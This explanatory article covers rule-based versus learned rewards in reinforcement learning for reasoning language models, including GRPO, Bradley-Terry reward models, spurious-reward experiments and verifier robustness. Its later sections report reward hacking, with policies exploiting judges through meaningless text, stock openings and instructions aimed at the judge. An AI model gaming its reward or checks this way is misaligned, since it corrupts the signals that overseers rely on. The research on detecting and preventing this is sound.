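# Rule-based rewards, learned reward models and the sparse-reward problem in training language models to reason

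## How rewards train a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. A large language model learning to reason about mathematics, code or puzzles attempts a problem several times. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats. This stage follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. AI companies have invested heavily in reinforcement learning for reasoning since OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024.

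A rule-based reward comes from a fixed program, for example one that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs a set of software tests. The reward can also come from a learned reward model, a second neural network that predicts how good an answer is. Training on scores that a program can check is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the term comes from a 2024 project in which he took part. Strict rules can lead to the well-known sparse-reward problem, in which almost every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has almost nothing to learn from.

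### An attempt and its score

Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy". It produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different answers, some of which may be right and others wrong.

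A response to a reasoning task usually consists of a chain of reasoning followed by a final answer in a fixed format. One such task is a 4 by 4 Sudoku, where the solver must fill the blanks so that every row, column and 2 by 2 box contains each digit from 1 to 4 exactly once. *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) uses a Sudoku prompt that requires the reasoning inside one pair of tags and the finished grid inside another, so that a program can extract only the grid. The puzzle below is the sample from that prompt with one more cell filled in, which leaves eight blanks. Its only solution and an imagined attempt appear beside it.

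```
Puzzle       Solution     Attempt
2 4 _ 1      2 4 3 1      2 4 3 1
_ _ 2 _      3 1 2 4      4 3 2 1
1 _ _ 3      1 2 4 3      1 2 4 3
_ 3 1 _      4 3 1 2      4 3 1 2
```

The simplest rule for such a task is the exact-match reward, which is 1 if the whole grid matches the solution and 0 otherwise. It ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound deduction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this explicit by defining one indicator for a correct chain of reasoning and another for a correct final answer, and setting the reward equal to the answer indicator.

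### From a score to an update

The rule that turns scores into learning is the policy gradient. For each attempt, the algorithm works out which small change to the parameters would make that attempt more likely. It then multiplies that change by a number expressing how good the attempt was. A positive number raises the attempt's probability, a negative number lowers it, and zero leaves it alone. Averaged over a group of $G$ attempts, the update is

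$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the $i$-th attempt, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability of that attempt under a policy with parameters $\theta$. The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of steepest increase, and $J$ is the average reward that training tries to raise. The multiplier $A_i$ is the advantage, which Lambert describes as how good an answer is relative to the average.

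Using an advantage has two benefits over using the raw reward. With raw rewards of 1 and 0, a wrong attempt would have a multiplier of zero, so only correct attempts would directly affect the update. Raw rewards also make the estimate of the update noisy, since it rests on a handful of random draws. Subtracting a suitable baseline reduces the noise without changing the direction of the update on average, a standard result that *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) restates and builds on.

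Algorithms differ mainly in how they get the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the usual choice for language models, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward to expect. Shao and colleagues, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), dropped that network. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline. The advantage of attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

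$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation, a measure of the spread of the rewards. Every token in the attempt gets this same advantage, in the reasoning and in the final answer alike. The full method also limits how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

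Suppose the policy attempts the Sudoku four times and solves it once. Under exact match the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a population standard deviation of about 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the solved grid and the reasoning before it more likely, and the other three attempts less likely.

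These figures use the population form of the standard deviation, as Li and colleagues do. The derivation in *SPPO* (2026) starts from the sample form, which divides by one less than the group size and would give 1.5 for the correct attempt and −0.5 for each wrong one. In both forms, the correct attempt's value is three times the size of a wrong attempt's and has the opposite sign.

For right-or-wrong rewards, the advantages depend only on the share of correct attempts, $\hat{p}$. Li and colleagues derive $\sqrt{(1-\hat{p})/\hat{p}}$ for a correct attempt and $-\sqrt{\hat{p}/(1-\hat{p})}$ for a wrong one. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used groups of 16, in which a single correct attempt has an advantage of about 3.87 and a single wrong one about −3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation inflates these values and gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts agree. A variant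 called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the correct Sudoku attempt would have an advantage of 0.75 and the three wrong ones −0.25. Lambert points out that this reduces the weight of hard questions that only one or two attempts solve, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

If all the attempts in a group get the same reward, whether they are all correct or all wrong, every advantage is zero because each reward equals the mean. The spread in the denominator is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing zero by zero, as the formula in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) shows. The penalty for drift may still move the parameters a little, but the rewards have no influence on that question's share of the update. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, calls this "advantage collapse".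 How often it happens depends on how hard the tasks are for the policy.

### Reward models learned from comparisons

An exact-match rule needs a reference answer, and many tasks have none. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost, where a score has to reflect clarity and completeness as well as accuracy. People find it easier to choose the better of two explanations than to score one, so reward models are usually trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and answer.

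The link between pairs and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the stronger one usually, though not always, wins. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}}$$

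Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over all pairs. If both answers score the same, the probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13 and the network gets a strong correction.

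The formula uses only the difference between the scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. GRPO suits such scores because subtracting the group mean removes any constant they share. Shao and colleagues noted that GRPO's group comparisons fit well with reward models, which are also trained on comparisons, and they used a learned reward model rather than a rule in their own GRPO runs.

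The pairs can also record correctness instead of taste, if a developer takes a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and marks the correct one as chosen. A reward model trained on these pairs is still a Bradley-Terry model, and its score is still an estimate, because it has learned from examples what correct solutions tend to look like. The exact-match program, by contrast, compares the grid with the solution every time.

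### Outcomes, steps and repeated tries

An outcome reward scores the final answer, and a process reward scores the steps leading to it. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) distinguish the two by timing: an outcome reward is zero at every token except the last, while a step-level reward arrives at the end of each reasoning step. In the Sudoku, an outcome reward depends on the finished grid, but a process reward could give credit for the deduction that the top row lacks only a 3 and withhold it from the faulty step that later spoiled the second row.

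Process rewards usually need a learned model, because a program can rarely check a step in ordinary language. Lambert describes the common design, in which the training data label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect and the model learns to predict the label. Process rewards can assign credit more finely than outcome rewards. Under an outcome reward, GRPO penalises every token of a failed attempt equally, including those in correct deductions. In the process-reward version that Shao and colleagues tried, GRPO normalises the step scores across the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. Different parts of one attempt can therefore get different advantages. However, labelling steps takes far more work than labelling final answers.

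Whether a reward scores the outcome or the process is separate from whether it uses a rule or a learned model. Exact match and a Bradley-Terry model that assigns one score to a whole solution are both outcome rewards, but the first is rule-based and the second is learned.

Evaluations need one more measure. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single try. If a policy solves a given problem with probability $p$ on each independent try, then

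$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, so a puzzle that the policy solves one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@5 of 67%. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) reports a pass@5 of 74.2% on Sudoku for an ordinary single policy trained for this measure. The policy's success rate on a single try may be lower. Pass@k also matters during training because, when k is the group size, it is the chance that a GRPO group contains a correct attempt.

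### One attempt under three rewards

The attempt printed beside the puzzle fills five of the eight blanks correctly. The three wrong digits are in the second row. Each row contains 1 to 4 once, but three columns repeat a digit.

Exact match gives this attempt 0, the same score as a grid with every blank wrong.

Cell accuracy is a partial-credit reward, a rule-based score that rises with the share of the answer that is right. *GDSD* (2026) defines it for 4 by 4 Sudoku as the number of correctly filled empty cells divided by the number of empty cells, which here is 5/8, or 0.625. *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) explains that the count leaves out the digits supplied by the puzzle in order to measure reasoning and not copying. Over all 16 cells, the attempt would score 13/16, and a policy could score 0.5 just by copying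 the eight given digits. Cell accuracy is still an outcome reward because it depends only on the finished grid.

A learned reward model's score for the attempt depends on how the model was trained. It might score the attempt higher or lower than a grid with seven blanks filled in correctly, because the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't tie the score to the number of correct cells.

A reward based on an exact rule is hard to earn without solving the problem, but a policy that never solves it gets zero every time and learns nothing. Partial credit and learned reward models can score failed attempts differently, so the policy can learn from them, but it may then raise its score without ever producing a complete solution.

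## The case for checking answers by rule

Checking answers by rule is useful because training optimizes the policy against a reward for thousands of steps. A fixed comparison with a known answer applies the same test throughout, however much the policy changes. A learned reward model makes mistakes that the policy can find and repeatedly exploit.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the term RLVR to Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI's 2024 recipe for training a language model after pre-training. The programs that score answers in RLVR need little compute and no human judgement of individual answers. The survey also cites an earlier one by Srivastava and Aggarwal, who hold that RLVR almost eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. That is the hope behind the method, though later evidence of models gaming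 rules has weakened the claim.

### How a program checks an answer

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces GURU, a collection of about 92,000 problems with typical rules for checking answers. For a mathematics problem, the prompt includes an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box. The checker extracts the contents of the box, ignores the reasoning, and normalises the notation. It then gives a reward of 1 if the answer and the reference are the same string, are equal as numbers, or have a difference that the algebra program SymPy can simplify to zero.

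Suppose the reference answer is $x^2+2x+1$ and the box contains $(x+1)^2$. The strings differ and neither expression converts to a number, but SymPy simplifies their difference to 0, so the reward is 1. If the box contains $x^2+1$, the difference is $-2x$ and the reward is 0.

Every reward in GURU is 1 or 0, and the condition for earning 1 depends on the domain.

| Domain | Typical task | Condition for a reward of 1 |
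|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Competition problems | The boxed answer matches as a string, as a number or after symbolic simplification |
| Code | Programming problems | The program passes every test |
| Logic | Zebra puzzles, ordering puzzles, graph puzzles, ARC grids | Every element matches the reference |
| Simulation | Predicting a program's output or inferring its input | The answer is strictly identical to the reference |
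| Tabular | Questions about one or more tables | Same as for mathematics |
| Science | University-level physics, chemistry and biology | A language model with 1.5 billion parameters accepts the answer as matching the reference |

The logic rule is the strictest in practice because the answers have many parts. In a zebra puzzle, the model must work out who owns what from a list of clues, and the GURU versions have at least 10 objects and 5 attributes. In an ARC task, the model sees a few examples of a transformation on a coloured grid and must produce the result for a new grid. That grid can be as large as 30 by 30, and one wrong cell out of 900 makes the reward 0.

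For code, the checker runs the program on at most eight tests per problem, with a limit of 30 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory. Cheng and colleagues discarded any problem whose own reference solution failed its tests, because a rule can't be more reliable than the reference it depends on. Results also depend on how answers are extracted. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from the Tülu 3 project that the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points.

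Science is the only GURU domain where Cheng and colleagues used a learned verifier, because its answers are often open-ended. They considered the verifier and the data noisier than in other domains and filtered the questions more strictly, from about 31,700 to 3,600.

The best evidence for rules is that they rarely accept wrong answers. On mathematics, according to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers have a precision of at least 0.99, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 answers they accept are correct. In one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a rule accepted no wrong answers, while a language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of them. The rule also rejected 10.4% of the correct answers, which learned judges may be able to fix. But rejecting a correct answer only denies the policy a reward, which is less harmful than training it to produce more wrong answers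 by accepting them.

### Why training finds a reward model's errors

A few mistakes only slightly lower a reward model's accuracy when it is tested on a fixed set of answers, but in training the answers change in response to its scores. Suppose a policy makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, all wrong, and the reward model accepts one because it opens with a confident phrase. Under GRPO, that attempt gets the same large advantage as a lone correct answer would. The update makes the phrase more likely, and as this repeats, wrong answers that open with it, rare at first, become the policy's usual output.

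Random errors do much less harm. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that a checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If the errors depend on nothing else, a wrong answer earns $\rho^+$ on average and a right one earns $1-\rho^-$. The gap between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Subtracting the group average removes the average reward that correct and wrong answers share, so the learning signal is multiplied by $J$, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. With both error rates at 10%, $J$ is 0.8, and the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. At $J=0$ the reward carries no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

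The formula fails when errors depend on something the policy controls, such as a keyword. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Egashira and colleagues planted flaws in a rule-based checker for arithmetic. One flaw, triggered by the word "python", reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy did not exploit another flaw that worked only half the time, because doing so had too little advantage over answering correctly.

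Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same process for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human judgements throughout training would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, optimised a policy against a proxy, and tracked what happened to the gold score. They measured the policy's distance from its starting point as $d$, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For reinforcement learning, the change in the gold score fitted the curve

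$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that depend on the proxy. While $d$ is small, $\alpha$ dominates and the gold score rises. As $d$ grows, the term $\beta \log d$ catches up. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain is gone at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and is back where it started at $d \approx 7.4$. The proxy score goes on rising after the gold score has turned.

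A plausible explanation is that the two models give similar rankings when answers differ greatly in quality, such as a coherent answer and a garbled one, so early training raises both scores. After that, exploiting the proxy's errors is the easiest remaining way to raise the proxy score. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the fall in these experiments but did not prevent it.

Later work found similar divergences in models trained to reason. Gupta and Joshi list several:

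- Huang and colleagues trained a policy on mathematics against a fine-tuned judge that writes out its verdicts, and the judge's reward parted from true accuracy near step 450.
- Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model to score whole solutions. One policy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 71% to 31%.
- Zhao and colleagues used a judge that was susceptible to stock opening phrases, and 94% of the policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:".

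A verifier can also become less accurate without anyone gaming it. In one study that the survey covers, a verifier with no reference answer correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. But Huang and colleagues found that a discriminative verifier, a learned model that classifies an answer directly without writing an explanation, resisted the attacks that fooled verifiers that write one.

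### DeepSeek's reasons for using rules

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-AI used rules wherever they could validate an answer, such as a boxed result in mathematics or a program with test cases, because rules were more reliable and harder to manipulate. It used a learned reward model for free-form answers and creative writing. To make reward hacking less likely, it trained that model on data that included the reasoning behind each judgement.

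*DeepSeek-R1* went further and excluded neural reward models from reasoning tasks, whether they scored outcomes or steps. Its developers had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale training. They also objected to retraining the models, which takes substantial computing power and complicates the procedure. Retraining is the natural remedy once a policy has learned to exploit a reward model, but the improved model has errors of its own and may need retraining again. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model had the same architecture as R1, which has 671 billion parameters. The rule-based checks needed no GPU memory for a model, though they took time to run.

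R1-Zero's results made rule-based rewards popular. DeepSeek trained the model from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, without first showing it worked solutions. The reward was an equally weighted sum of a score for accuracy and a score for using the required format. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition in which every answer is a whole number, accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the MATH benchmark's five levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

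Factors other than the reward also contributed. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens. They also limited the tasks to ones whose answers a rule could check. For example, they left proofs out of the mathematics set because their correctness is hard to determine.

For the final R1 model, DeepSeek did use learned reward models on general requests. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. To guard against known biases, the developers had each pair judged four times with the answers in random order, kept only pairs with clear differences, and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. Even so, in one run documented in the supplement, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, fell.

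DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. Over the whole stage, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. The Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029, so brief use of the reward model evidently did not prevent programming from improving.

The Codeforces decline is good evidence that a preference model is a poor guide to reasoning. It is weaker evidence against learned judges of correctness, because this model had trained only on non-reasoning questions and had never learned to tell a working program from a broken one. DeepSeek did use a model to judge correctness when it collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for supervised fine-tuning, where DeepSeek-V3 compared some of the answers with the reference. DeepSeek-V3 only filtered finished answers, so a policy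 had no chance to adapt to its mistakes over successive training steps.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

R1-Zero's improvement may not have come from the quality of its reward. One way to test this is to replace the reward with a bad one and see whether the gains disappear. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model with extra training in mathematics. They kept the training problems and GRPO settings the same and changed only the condition for earning a reward of 1. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

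| Reward | Condition for a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | The answer matches a label known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | The response contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 |

A reward assigned by coin flip has error rates of 50% each, so the formula gives a $J$ of zero and training on it should not improve the model. The incorrect reward is never given for a right answer, so its $J$ is negative and training on it should make the model worse. Yet both came close to matching the true reward. On AIME 2024, the test DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones.

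The effect depended heavily on the model. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with the incorrect reward, but Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards. The effect also depended on the test. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

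Shao, Li and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, which it already did in 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with any of the weak or spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. With correct rewards, the share rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

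They then manipulated the habit directly by starting each answer with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python". This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points. When they withheld the reward from any answer containing "python", the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but correct rewards still helped. The incorrect reward also still helped, though less on harder tests, so code cannot be the whole explanation.

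A random reward does not favour code, so something else had to. The team pointed to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can usefully shift a token's probability. The limit is proportional to that probability, so with a typical setting of 20%, a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the limit applies, while a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argued that under random rewards, this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the steady gains disappeared, and results in repeated runs went up or down by chance. As a check on the set-up, they also tried a reward that was always zero, which changed nothing.

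### Competing explanations

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blamed contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% of them correctly, despite seeing only part of each question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen completed none of the problems word for word.

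The same researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these with correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly reduced the model's ability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) analyses Qwen's internal layers and links the gains from spurious rewards to shortcuts for recalling memorised material, which supports the contamination account.

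Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better before training without the official chat template, and that much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up from the team behind the original experiment, reports a "spurious prompt" that improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

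Other results suggest that contamination is not the only cause. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards improved QwQ-32B and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on R1's outputs. The Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two types of logic task but not on the others.

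Chen and colleagues also rejected the clipping explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. This contradicts the earlier result. But both teams saw large differences between runs, and a handful of runs is weak evidence for either conclusion.

Their own explanation is that stronger models lose less from random rewards. Take a group of $G$ attempts of which $n_c$ are correct. With accurate rewards, the total push towards the correct attempts, before dividing by the standard deviation, is

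$$n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right)$$

Chen and colleagues show that when $n_c$ of $G$ attempts are correct, coin-flip rewards remove an average of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ from this push. In a group of 16, the expected loss is 4 when half the attempts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The smaller loss at higher accuracy fits their observation that accurate models train more smoothly. But the expression for the loss equals the one for the push itself, so random rewards remove, on average, all of the useful signal. The calculation can explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why the model should improve.

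Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, looked for the cause in the starting model. They compared two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of pre-training and one from early in mid-training, a later phase that uses more carefully chosen, task-focused data. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The test used synthetic arithmetic word problems, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain the gains. When both trained on answers from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When both trained on answers from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points. The best single run raised the later version from 13.5% to 80.0%, a much larger gain than average.

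In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, random rewards raised one checkpoint's score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score never rose above 23%. Such training can apparently strengthen an approach the model already has, if the prompt cues the model to use it. The starting model mattered just as much when the rewards were correct. Two checkpoints that both began at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs.

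These findings limit what R1-Zero's results can show about its reward. AIME 2024 took place before the July 2024 cut-off of the base model's training data. DeepSeek removed passages that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that paraphrased questions could have slipped through. The base model had also trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so some of the rise may reflect skills it already had. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao, Li and colleagues warn that Qwen models can show large gains without a real improvement in capability.

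The experiment on freshly generated arithmetic is better evidence that correct rewards matter, because it changed only the reward and kept the model and problems the same. But it does not show that the rewards must come from a rule, since a learned verifier that accepted and rejected the same answers would have produced the same updates. The advantage of a rule therefore depends on how accurate learned verifiers can be and how long they stay accurate while a policy trains against them.

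## The case for learned reward models and judges

Supporters of learned rewards point to the limits of rules. A rule rejects correct answers written in a form its programmers did not expect. It works only for tasks with short answers that a program can compare with a reference, which leaves out proofs, medical advice and most writing. It also gives every wrong attempt the same zero, so the policy cannot learn that one failure came closer than another. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hybrid Reinforcement* that this skews training towards easy problems, because a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal.

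A model that reads the answer could avoid these problems if it were accurate enough. This could be a learned reward model or a model-based verifier, often called a judge, that decides whether the answer is correct.

### Correct answers that rules reject

Suppose a problem asks for an angle, the reference answer is $\pi/4$, and the policy answers 45°. A rule that cannot convert units scores this correct answer 0. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such false negatives occur, using 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training datasets and answers from models of varying strength. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the reference, and it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers.

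Three popular rule-based checkers had the high precision described earlier, but their recall, the share of correct answers they accepted, was lower. On answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, a checker that mainly matches strings had an average recall of 86%, and two that interpret mathematical notation averaged 92% and 93%. On Skywork-OR1, the hardest collection in those averages, recall was between 78% and 88%. On a separate collection of general science questions, it was between 35% and 58%. Recall also tended to be lower on answers from stronger models, since they solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

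Some of these errors come from how a checker is configured. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Whitespace and punctuation caused most of one configuration's failures. Better programming could fix those without a learned model, and *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes an easy way to find such errors. A program rewrites a reference answer, either keeping or changing its meaning, and records whether the checker accepts the result. The angle example is harder to fix because the rule would have to depend on the question.

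When a rule rejects a correct solution (a false negative) but accepts another attempt in the same GRPO group, the correct solution gets a negative advantage, and the update makes it less likely. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. Repairing the false negatives raised the trained policy's score from 51.82 to 54.46. Policies can also adapt to a faulty rule. In another experiment in their survey, a policy learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

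### Adding a judge to the rule

Huang and colleagues tried a hybrid in which a judge checks only the answers that the rule rejects. This keeps the rule's acceptances, which are nearly always right. They tested several judges, including three with 1.5 billion parameters. The first was a reasoning model with no special training as a judge. They made the second by fine-tuning the first on about 20,000 of its own judgements that matched GPT-4o's. The third was general-verifier, which a different team had trained to check answers.

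Among the answers the rule had rejected, the ordinary model recovered 49% of the correct ones, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 62% and 73%, and general-verifier reached 86% and 90%. But a small judge could not replace the rule. Used alone, the ordinary model accepted only about 76% of all correct answers, fewer than any of the three rules did on the mathematics collections, partly because it overthought simple cases.

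A policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was then trained against each combination. In the table, recall is the average on the fixed mathematics answers, and the other columns show the best result from each training run. For the two mathematics collections, DeepscaleR and Skywork-OR1, the result is an average over six benchmarks, on which the policy began at 41.0. For science, the result is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, on which the policy began at 36.4.

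| Checker | Recall on fixed answers | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 93% | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule and ordinary model | 96% | 57.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Rule and fine-tuned judge | 97% | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rule and general-verifier | 99% | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The ordinary model added 2.3 points on DeepscaleR but increased training time by 25.7%. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on fixed answers but much less useful in training. In the DeepscaleR run, its rewards diverged from true accuracy near step 450. The policy had learned to submit either a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text, which the judge accepted as correct. The policy's performance then collapsed, which the table does not show because it gives the best result from each run. In the science run, after about 200 steps,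 the judge's reward diverged from one based on GPT-4o's decisions.

Higher accuracy on fixed answers therefore does not guarantee a better reward. Gupta and Joshi report a similar case in which a verifier far more accurate than a standard rule improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Accuracy still matters at the extremes. In another study they cite, judges at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while those at least 92% accurate improved it.

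### What makes judges accept wrong answers

Huang and colleagues then tested the judges directly with deliberately wrong answers to 471 problems. They used 13 patterns, which fall into a few broad kinds:

- nearly empty answers and meaningless text;
- openings that sound like the start of careful reasoning or assert that the answer is right;
- explanations given in place of an answer;
- formatting code;
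- instructions addressed to the judge.

All the judges that write out their reasoning before deciding were vulnerable to at least some of these. A small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of the explanations. Fine-tuning the ordinary reasoning model as a judge raised its acceptance of misleading openings from 21.7% to 35.0%. Larger models were usually less vulnerable, but a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model still accepted 12.0% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 1.2% for a general model of the same size.

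xVerify, which gives only a verdict, resisted almost all of them. In a training run with its 3-billion-parameter version, the judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of the one based on GPT-4o, and accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 21.7%, as good as with any other checker in that experiment. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence the verdict. They also suggest that training on a simple right-or-wrong decision teaches a model to ignore superficial features. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

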